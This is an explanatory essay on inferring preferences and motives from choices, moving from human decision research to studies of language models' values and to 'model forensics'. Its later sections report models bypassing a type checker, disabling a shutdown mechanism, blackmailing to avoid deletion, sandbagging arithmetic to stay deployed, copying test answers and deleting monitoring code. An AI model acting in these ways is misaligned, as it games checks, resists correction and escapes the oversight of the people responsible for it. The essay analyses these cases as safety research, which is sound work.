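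The test applies to choices between two options. It assumes that a larger difference in value at the moment of choice leads to a faster response, and that differences of the same size lead to equally fast responses whichever option they favour. The observer does not need to know exactly how response time depends on the difference in value.

An observer who also assumes symmetry can learn about choices the person has never made. If the woman is quick to choose tea over water but slow to choose tea over juice, her preference for tea is stronger over water than over juice, so she should prefer juice to water. Because her choices are noisy, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare percentiles of her response times, since averages would be the wrong measure. If she chooses tea over juice 80% of the time, they use the time within which she made 20/80, or a quarter, of those tea choices, and they adjust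 the fraction in the same way for tea and water.

The test can go wrong, as it does for Dora. Her generous choices are both more frequent and faster, so they lead at every time limit. The test result therefore indicates that she values the generous division more, even though the sums did not affect her choices at all. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test works for people who choose as the drift-diffusion model describes, but only if the tally starts in the middle. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, have since developed a method for surveys that also measures response bias, so that researchers can correct for it.

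Even correctly identifying what an agent prefers does not establish why the agent prefers it. A dinner guest who wants approval may pass over the largest apple just as quickly as a polite guest.

### What people look at

Watching which information people look up can help to test a theory about how they reach a choice. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles by considering one reason at a time. For gambles without losses, the rule is:

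1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better smallest prize.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where the smallest prize is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Suppose someone can have £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. The smallest prizes are £30 and nothing, which differ by more than £4, so a person who follows the rule takes the £30 without considering the 80%. A person who weighs each prize by its probability and dislikes risk may also take the £30. Brandstätter and his colleagues tested the rule on 260 problems from earlier research. It predicted the majority's choice more often than cumulative prospect theory did, a leading theory in which people weigh prizes by probabilities.

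Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen replied in 2008 that a theory about the steps people take needs evidence about those steps. They hid the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen, which participants opened with a mouse. A person who follows the rule should compare the smallest prizes of the two gambles and often stop there. Instead, participants frequently moved between a prize and its probability, as they would if combining the two.

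Defenders of the rule can answer that people read all the numbers once before applying any rule, and that this first reading produces many of the same moves. What people look at afterward is therefore a better test. The results still make it less likely that the rule describes how most participants thought, however well it predicts their choices, but they don't show that people combine prizes and probabilities as prospect theory describes.

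Looking can also be an effect of a preference. *The framing of choice nudges prolonged processing in the evaluation of food* describes a well-established finding that people choosing between items on display look longer at the one they will choose. If a tenant looks at photographs of a kitchen for a long time, the kitchen may matter a lot to her, or she may already be leaning towards that flat for another reason.

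### Empathy or reciprocity

Batson's experiments separated motives for helping by creating situations in which the motives led to different choices. In *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives* (*Science*, 2016), Grit Hein and colleagues instead gave people different motives for the same choice and used brain scans to try to tell the motives apart.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to an empathy group or a reciprocity group, and analysed data from 18 people in the first and 16 in the second. Each participant met two partners who secretly worked for the researchers. In the empathy group, the participant repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner repeatedly gave up money to spare the participant from shocks. The other partner in each group did neither, and served as a baseline. Participants in both groups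 received the same number of shocks themselves.

Participants then lay in a brain scanner and divided money between themselves and one partner at a time. They could give up some of their own money so that the partner got more. They helped the empathy partner and the reciprocity partner more often than the baseline partners, and the increase was similar in both groups. In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that the two increases were the same was 84%.

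Helping also involved the same three brain regions in both groups: the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum. Hein and colleagues found no region that was more active under one motive than the other, even with a very lenient threshold. They therefore estimated how strongly activity in one region affected activity in another. This gave seven numbers for each participant, four for connections between the regions and three for inputs from elsewhere, all measured relative to that participant's decisions to help the baseline partner. For each participant, they trained a computer program on everyone else's numbers and used it to predict which group that participant belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

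| Information the program used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All seven connectivity measures | 68% |
| The three most informative connections | 77% |
| Activity in the three regions | 55% |
| Increase in helping over the baseline | 41% |
| Increase in helping and level of helping at baseline | 64% |

Both results from connectivity alone were statistically significant. The most informative connection ran from the insula to the striatum. It was strongly positive when participants helped out of reciprocity and slightly negative when they helped out of empathy.

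This is modest evidence about any one person. If the program is right 68% of the time for both motives, a guess of "reciprocity" has a likelihood ratio of 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2. The 77% figure may be too optimistic, because it was the best result from the seven sets of measures Hein and colleagues tried. Both figures come from only 34 people.

Choices were also more informative than the similar averages suggest. Empathy increased helping among people who had given little to the baseline partner, while reciprocity increased it among those who had already given a lot, so the two motives were not quite choice-equivalent. The program was right 64% of the time when it had both measures of helping, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 83% when it had the corresponding baseline figures for connectivity as well, so the brain data still did better.

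The researchers knew what each participant had experienced, but not which motive each one had acted on. Participants liked the baseline partner less than the partner who had spared them shocks, and those who liked the sparing partner most had the strongest connection from the insula to the striatum. The program may have detected liking rather than a wish to repay a kindness.

In *The neural computation of human prosocial choices in complex motivational states* (2022), Saulin, Horn and colleagues used similar methods to induce the motives in 33 women, who each met four partners. The women made the generous choice 77% of the time with the empathy partner, 73% with the reciprocity partner, 77% with the partner for whom they had both motives, and 68% with the baseline partner. Both motives again increased helping, but this time empathy did so significantly more than reciprocity. The researchers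 looked for brain activity that tracked changes in how the women reached their choices, but they did not test whether connectivity can tell the motives apart.

They also fitted the drift-diffusion model. The women had a larger head start towards the generous option when they had both motives than when they had reciprocity alone, but their drift hardly differed. So a head start can come from a motive. Dora's leaning towards generosity may reflect something she cares about, even though the particular sums do not sway her.

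### From an active region to a motive

Hein and colleagues knew which motive they had tried to induce. Researchers who do not know the motive sometimes infer it from brain activity. For example, they may reason that because the insula is active when people feel empathy, a helper whose insula is active feels empathy. The psychologist Russell Poldrack discussed this reasoning, called reverse inference, in a 2006 paper. The inference is weaker the more often the insula is active when people do not feel empathy.

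Suppose, using invented figures, that the insula is active in 80% of people who help out of empathy. If it is active in 60% of people who help out of reciprocity, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 60, or about 1.33. An observer who began with even odds and sees the insula active should put the probability of empathy at 57%. If the insula is active in only 10% of people who help out of reciprocity, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 89%.

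Textbooks associate Broca's area with language, but the area is also active in many other tasks. Using a database of published brain studies, Poldrack calculated that activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from an assumed 50% to only 69%.

Brain regions that respond to social situations are often not specific to one mental process either. *Neural Mechanisms of Reciprocity Availability and Expectancy Violation During Social Interaction* reports that cues about whether another person would reciprocate affected activity in many parts of the brain, with no sign of a mechanism specific to reciprocity. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* compares people's brain activity when they helped out of empathy alone and when they could also earn a bonus. The temporoparietal junction was more active when a bonus was available. Earlier research had linked this region both to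 understanding what others think and to overcoming selfish impulses, so its activity could mean that a helper was considering the other person's needs or trying not to think about the money.

Hein's method avoids the usual mistake because the program is trained on data from people in both groups, and so takes account of how common each pattern is under each motive. But it can identify only the motives it was trained on. If a participant helped to impress the researchers, the program would still label the motive as empathy or reciprocity.

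Another of Hein's findings has the same problem. When participants helped a baseline partner, the connections between their brain regions looked much like those in people who helped out of empathy. To support the conclusion that people help strangers out of empathy, researchers would have to show that other likely motives, such as a sense of fairness, produce a different pattern.

### Brain data and explanation by reasons

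Some neuroeconomists, who study economic behaviour through the brain, hope that explanations based on brain processes will eventually replace those based on beliefs and preferences. Dietrich and List accept that the physical facts determine all the facts about a person's mind, but they deny that the best explanation of what someone does must therefore be physical. Many different brain states can correspond to the same belief, and most of the differences between those states don't affect what the person does.

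They give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. It is much simpler to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen than to trace the signals from its senses to its muscles. This explanation is also easier to adapt. If the cat smells food in the living room instead, one can predict that it will go there, but nobody could work out all the corresponding changes in its brain.

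Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not become a branch of neuroscience, but they do not see this as a reason to leave out the mind. Brain data can still help decide which mental explanation is right.

Suppose a participant in Hein's experiment learns that the kind partner was following instructions and never gave up any money. If the participant had been helping to repay a kindness, the help should decrease. The strength of a connection between the insula and the striatum supports this prediction only because it is evidence of reciprocity, which explains why the participant would help less.

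An agent's reasons do not always explain its behaviour better than a physical description of its brain does. Dietrich and List treat the choice between levels of description as an empirical question about which one reveals the most useful regularities, and a doctor treating a brain tumour has good reason to think about the patient's brain in physical terms. If a cautious man starts giving his savings to strangers soon after a stroke, the brain damage may explain the change better than anything he believes or wants.

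## Reading values off a language model's choices

Unlike a person, a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) can answer the same question thousands of times without getting bored or remembering its earlier answers. This makes it easy to collect large records of choices, and researchers have used them to look for values in the models, much as economists do with shoppers. They face the familiar problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the newer problem that trivial changes to a question can change what a model chooses.

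### From forced choices to a scale of values

In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model's answers are partly random, so they usually asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders.

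They then fitted a random-utility model, the kind economists use for noisy choice, in which each outcome's value varies around an average. If outcome x has an average value of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the choices.

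Such a fit means little unless the choices are consistent. One test is to count cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The fitted values also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, with greater accuracy for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

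The most disturbing results were exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values saving one Japanese person roughly as much as saving ten Americans, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. This rate would follow if saving N lives had a value of ln N for Americans and ln N + 2.3 for Japanese people, since ln 10 is about 2.3. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

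But the choices in these experiments are hypothetical. Nobody receives a kayak, so each answer is closer to a verbal report than to a purchase.

### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country, it again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

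The forced choices may therefore have shown only how the model breaks ties. Someone who doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee may still say "tea" whenever a waiter insists on an answer. However, tie-breaking cannot account for an exchange rate of ten to one, because a model that valued all lives equally would save five Americans rather than one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their result does not explain this part of the original finding. The model may also answer "no preference" only because developers trained it to do so on sensitive subjects. A better test would offer unequal numbers of lives together with a neutral option.

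Khan and colleagues found the same instability elsewhere. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied whether the possible answers ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its ratings on three of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism.

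Mazeika and colleagues had made similar checks and found their rankings stable. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. Both sets of results can be right, because a model will rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact almost however it is asked. Rankings of 500 very different outcomes can therefore agree closely even when the order of similar outcomes, such as lives in different countries, changes a great deal.

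The order of the options also matters. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to pick something. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted values predict other choices much better. This gives their view some support, but averaging would also improve the predictions if the preference for a letter were a bias unrelated to the outcomes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the harsher view that a choice which flips with the order or the labels expresses no preference at all. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) still found the bias in every model tested, though less in the larger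 ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether two labels for the same option each receive half the choices, as they should.

### What stable values would predict

If a model's choices reflect stable values, those values should predict its choices in new situations. Making an option better should make the model choose it more often, and its preferences should show up in its actions as well as its statements. Several studies in 2026 tested these predictions.

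In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over a given statement at least as often as before. This held from the first version to the seventh in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Their ability to tell which version was better did not always carry over to other comparisons.

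Most curves rose overall, but the test is strict, and one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. The lowest score came from a model whose choice probabilities the researchers read directly, so even a tiny dip counted. Yet a model that never chooses any of the seven versions passes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat, so some of its apparent coherence may be indifference to the improvements.

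Larger models were not reliably more coherent on this test, although letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering improved coherence at every size. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that more capable models were more consistent, but they measured consistency by counting cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. A model can rank a fixed set of options without cycles and still respond erratically when one of the options improves.

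Wang and colleagues also made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The study estimated that the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", but a wish to please is only one explanation. A model might also avoid these questions because its training discouraged upsetting people, or because the questions are harder to answer well. Making the model do the task shows that the choice has consequences, but not why the model made it.

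Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted values to the choices of seven models, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the writer had been promised.

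| First text written with | Second text written with | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome as the prize | A dispreferred outcome as the prize | 51.2% |
| A plea for more effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| A reminder that the writer is "world-class" | A reminder that the writer is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the first result. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the harmful causes made their work worse, which suggests that they took some account of the prize. Their rankings evidently do not work as incentives in these tasks, though they might still affect other kinds of decisions.

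In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which each player gains by being selfish but the group gains if everyone cooperates. A model that contributes little may not care about the others, or it may care but look only one round ahead. So they estimated each model's values together with its tendencies to plan badly, repeat its last move and make random errors. The values they inferred from standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not consistently predict play, but what they learned from one game helped predict play in the other two.

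This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than agreement among 500 answers to the same kind of question. It still depends on assumptions about how a model errs, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Together, the 2026 studies suggest that models have preferences that extend across similar situations, but that a single list of values inferred from forced choices should not be expected to hold everywhere.

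### Playing a character

Methods for inferring an agent's values would be easier to check if someone already knew those values. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tried to set the values in advance by telling a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, which character to play. Each of 36 characters combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The characters moved around a grid and met people who needed help, offered bribes or demanded inspections. Starace and Soule then trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to identify each character from its behaviour.

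The classifiers identified a character's motivation 98–100% of the time (guessing would give 25%), but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time (guessing would give 11%). A character who wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, whereas one who helps a stranger may do so out of kindness, in hope of repayment or to gain an ally. Among the moral outlooks, the classifiers did best with chaotic evil (59.4%) and worst with lawful neutral (23.2%).

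The low figure may result as much from how the model played its characters as from the limits of inference. In one example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports him to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect that safety training kept the model from playing the character as evil. If a character labelled evil behaves well, no observer could recover the label from its conduct. The classifiers also did worse on other language models' behaviour, so 34% is not a general ceiling.

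Role-play of this kind can show whether a method recovers differences the researcher introduced, and what a model can do when asked. It does not show what the model values when it has not been told to play a role.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far instructions can move apparent values. It uses a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs three aims: telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about both. For example, a person who wants to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake may call it "not amazing". Telling language models to be informative or to be kind moved the inferred weights in the expected directions, but further than the same instructions move them in people.

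This shift could occur because the models have only weak values of their own about honesty and kindness, or because they have a strong and stable tendency to follow instructions. Removing the instruction does not fully solve the problem, because the helpful assistant that appears by default is also a character that developers trained the model to play. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes the values a model expresses by default from those it expresses on request, and reports that the two rely on partly shared and partly separate components.

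### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level, so the program's behaviour in training fitted both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When the researchers moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

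Rohin Shah and colleagues described similar cases in other systems the same year. In one, a language model had seen examples in which it had to ask for missing numbers before working out a sum. When no number was missing, it often still asked a needless question. Later work considers whether such a system had a goal at all, or had one and failed to act on it, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about goals from the failure.

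### Why animals are easier to interpret

An observer who sees a chimpanzee go for hidden food can safely assume that it wants to eat. Biologists broadly agree on what animals need, such as food, safety and mates, and this narrows the possible motives before any experiment. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Their training suggests candidate motives, but rewarding helpful answers might produce a system that aims to help, one that aims to please, or one that has only learned what helpful answers look like.

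An observer can compare a person's words with their deeds, but almost everything a language model does is produce text. If it writes that it would save a child before a computer, it may have made a choice, predicted what an assistant would say, or continued a story. The distinction between words and deeds is clearer when the model's text sends an email or deletes a file, but even then the model may treat the situation as fictional.

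Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ran into these problems in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they looked for clear examples of deception. A deceiver in the relevant sense tries to produce a false belief to achieve something, so calling a model deceptive requires claims about its beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think such claims are difficult to establish at best and may be underdetermined for current models.

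They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name rather than planning to mislead her.

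The suggested remedy is a counterfactual test, which reruns a situation with one feature changed to see whether the behaviour changes. This is easy to run on a language model, but changing the prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. A statement that contradicts its output elsewhere may therefore be an honest report of a different belief.

### False belief, odd preference or faulty execution

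Suppose a program has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, but it walks into a wall. It may have misjudged where it was, had an odd preference for that direction, or known where it was and where to go but failed to act on that knowledge. More training on reading maps would help only in the first case.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure these components separately in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, as it made 3,194 moves on a grid of this kind. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its values from its moves by inverse reinforcement learning. They then divided the value it lost through each move into two parts.

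For instance, suppose the program assigns probability 0.6 to being in square A and 0.4 to being in square B. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going left is worth the reverse. Going up is then the best move, with an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for going left. If the program goes left, the difference of 0.2 is its belief-action gap, which measures how badly the move fits its own beliefs and values. Even the best move falls 0.4 short of what the program could get if its position were certain, and that part of the loss is due to uncertainty.

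When the model could reason first instead of having to move at once, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore seems to have made its moves fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then went that way, which looks like faulty execution.

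These figures depend on how accurate the inferred values are. Those values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%. If the inferred values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on the model's values. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

### Perhaps there is no stable goal

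A more radical explanation of a model's odd behaviour is that no stable goal lies behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how much of models' error is systematic and how much is random. They used the standard division

error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is how far the average answer is from the target and the variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the target is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same error, but only the first errs in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second 1.

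Hägele and colleagues tested several models from summer 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its error. Larger models' errors were less random on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no less random, or even more random. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

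The result is a good reason not to infer a goal from a single failure, especially at the end of a long task, but it is weaker evidence that models have no goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam still makes scattered mistakes on the hardest questions because they don't know the answers. The method also needs a known target, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, so Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence about open-ended or hidden aims.

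Errors that look random against one target may be systematic against another. Suppose an employee wants a project to fail and makes a different mistake each day to avoid suspicion. The mistakes count as variance when compared with the correct work, because they differ from it in no consistent direction, yet they all harm the project. An observer would notice this only by asking what the mistakes had in common and considering sabotage as a possible goal.

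## Finding out why a model misbehaved

Suppose an AI company finds that its model has deleted the code that monitors it. The model may have wanted to speed up a slow program without realising what the code was for, or it may have wanted to escape monitoring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this example to explain why the company needs to know which. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model wanted to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

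The post calls a harmful act misalignment if the AI system knew the act went against what its user wanted and did it anyway, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied much the same test to models that cheated in its evaluations. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) classes the cheating as misalignment because the models knew users did not want it.

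It can be unclear what a language model knows. The post notes that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another, or that one part may produce an act while another represents the act as bad. It therefore uses "motivation" to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. This is close to Dennett's view that beliefs and desires are patterns in what an agent does.

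### Reading the reasoning, then changing the setting

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper by the same team, sets out a method for telling misalignment from mistakes, which the team now calls model forensics. It has two steps:

1. Read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, and list possible explanations for what it did.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts in a slightly different setting, then change the setting and run the model again.

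The chain of thought may not reflect what produced the behaviour, but it can suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise have considered. For example, when Anthropic planted fake, defamatory material about the company in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model reported made-up results. This looked like deception, but a closer reading suggested that the model had taken the material for an outsider's attempt to manipulate it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

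Nobody knows for certain why a model acted as it did, so the team cannot check its conclusions against the truth. Instead, it looks for independent experiments that support the same explanation, and these must not share a weakness. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and two experiments both look like tests, the second adds little evidence.

Changing the setting can also mislead researchers. If either of two causes is enough to make a model cheat, removing only one won't stop the cheating. An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. For instance, removing a threat from a story may make the story less believable.

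Researchers at Anthropic have automated part of this work. Their system uses an AI agent to edit prompts and measures the effect of each edit across 30 responses. Agents that also had tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted these effects no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Kimi and the type errors

In one of the team's cases, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to set up a type checker for a library of code. A type checker is a program that looks for a common sort of coding error, and this one had to run whenever anyone saved a change. Kimi then had to add a small file and save that change. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the change. Kimi could fix all the errors or, against its instructions, bypass the checker. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs.

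Kimi often remarked in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggested that it tended to choose whatever took less effort. If so, it should take fewer shortcuts when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors step by step, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly.

This result does not rule out a misunderstanding. Kimi might have thought that the user would not want such a large change to the code, and that belief would also have influenced it less as the number of errors fell. The researchers described the situation to Kimi as someone else's and asked what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. Together, the two results make laziness considerably more likely than a misunderstanding. But a model that gives the right answer when asked may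 not have considered that answer while it was working.

A model that takes a shortcut is misaligned only if it knows that the user would object. To test this, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. The researchers found no such difference.

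How much this tells us depends on how likely a guilty model was to hide its work. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model that knew it was breaking the rules would have shown signs of this with probability 0.4, and that an innocent model never would have. The likelihood ratio for finding no signs of hiding is then 0.6 / 1, so an observer who began with even odds should still put the probability of misalignment at about 38%. If the guilty model would have shown signs with probability 0.95, finding none would lower the observer's estimate to about 5%.

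The team gives several reasons why a misaligned model might not have shown the pattern. Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to see what the choice of review meant, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. One remedy is to run the test on a model known to hide its work, perhaps because researchers have told it to. If that model does not choose the narrow review either, the test cannot be relied on to detect hiding. The team concluded that Kimi's laziness was real. It found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said it could easily be wrong about that.

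### What it means when a behaviour disappears

Some of the most alarming behaviour in tests of AI models has become much rarer after small changes to the prompt. In one test, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, though their behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped resisting.

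In another test, a model learns that a company plans to delete it, and it can blackmail someone to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail 86% of the time. The prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

These results show that the ambiguity and the instruction affected the models' behavior, but they don't by themselves show what the models' goals were. If a man insults his brother only when drunk, keeping him sober stops the insults but doesn't tell us whether he has a grudge. Similarly, the instruction in the prompt might have created a concern with survival or brought out one that was already there.

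In the shutdown experiment, a clear order was enough to override any wish to keep running, which limits how strong that wish could have been. The blackmail result leaves more to explain, because the model still blackmailed someone in nearly a fifth of runs without the instruction. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that threats to a model and conflicts between its goals and its developer's also increase forbidden behaviour in other settings. But Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' written reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed someone. That is evidence against self-preservation as the motive, although a motive could affect what a model does without being written down.

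Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing bad behaviour in the original blackmail tests. That progress does not reveal the original motive either, because training can remove a behaviour without anyone learning what caused it.

In another example, Kimi had to improve a prompt so that another model would get better at maths in general, but it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But having to answer the question may also have made Kimi expect someone to check, which could deter a deliberate cheat too.

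### The dispute over o3

Researchers have disagreed over what such edits show about o3, an OpenAI model that sometimes gives wrong answers on purpose (sandbagging). In the test, the model has to answer arithmetic questions. It also finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not release it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

Sandbagging was among the behaviours that the forensics team examined in *Why did my model do that*, an earlier post. The team suspected that models read the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score. DeepSeek's R1 often said as much in its chain of thought. The team could not read o3's full chain of thought, so it designed two sets of edits using R1 and then tried them on o3:

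- It moved the passage about high scores to a log of changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that the developers had not meant the model to see it.
- It deleted a sentence in which the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer so that the passage stood out less, and marked the passage as being for developers only.

Each of the two sets of edits eliminated o3's sandbagging without telling the model to do its best. The team concluded that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the behaviour.

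Bronson Schoen, who had studied o3's sandbagging with colleagues in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, disagreed. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. Schoen argued that a merely confused model should have underperformed in those cases too.

The team answered that if the user wants to see whether the model can be deployed, a document saying that a high score will prevent deployment conflicts with that goal. A document saying that a high score will get the developers fired creates no such conflict, so there is less to be confused about. The pattern that Schoen described could therefore still come from confusion.

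Schoen then produced results from a wider set of prompts, with 200 runs for each condition. Many of these prompts did not include the sentence about deployment. o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree with many of them when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge. It did so with none of the prompts when the consequences were unrelated. The team accepted that these results answered its objection.

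Both sides also narrowed their claims. The team withdrew its claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and said that its own test results were consistent with confusion but that this explanation was far from proven. It remained confident about R1. Schoen agreed that confusion could explain o3's behaviour in the team's version of the test, which used a different document from the original. Schoen claimed only that a concern with deployment explained some of o3's sandbagging overall.

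Schoen and the team disagreed about how much the edits proved. Schoen expected that some combination of edits would remove almost any misbehaviour, even in a model trained to sandbag, and would not have found this reassuring. The team replied that it had designed the edits for another model, aiming only to reduce confusion, and that they had worked the first time. It had not searched for edits that worked on o3. This makes a lucky find less likely but does not show that the edits affected only confusion. If a model wanted to be deployed, for example, a note saying that it was not meant to see the policy might also make it worry more about getting caught.

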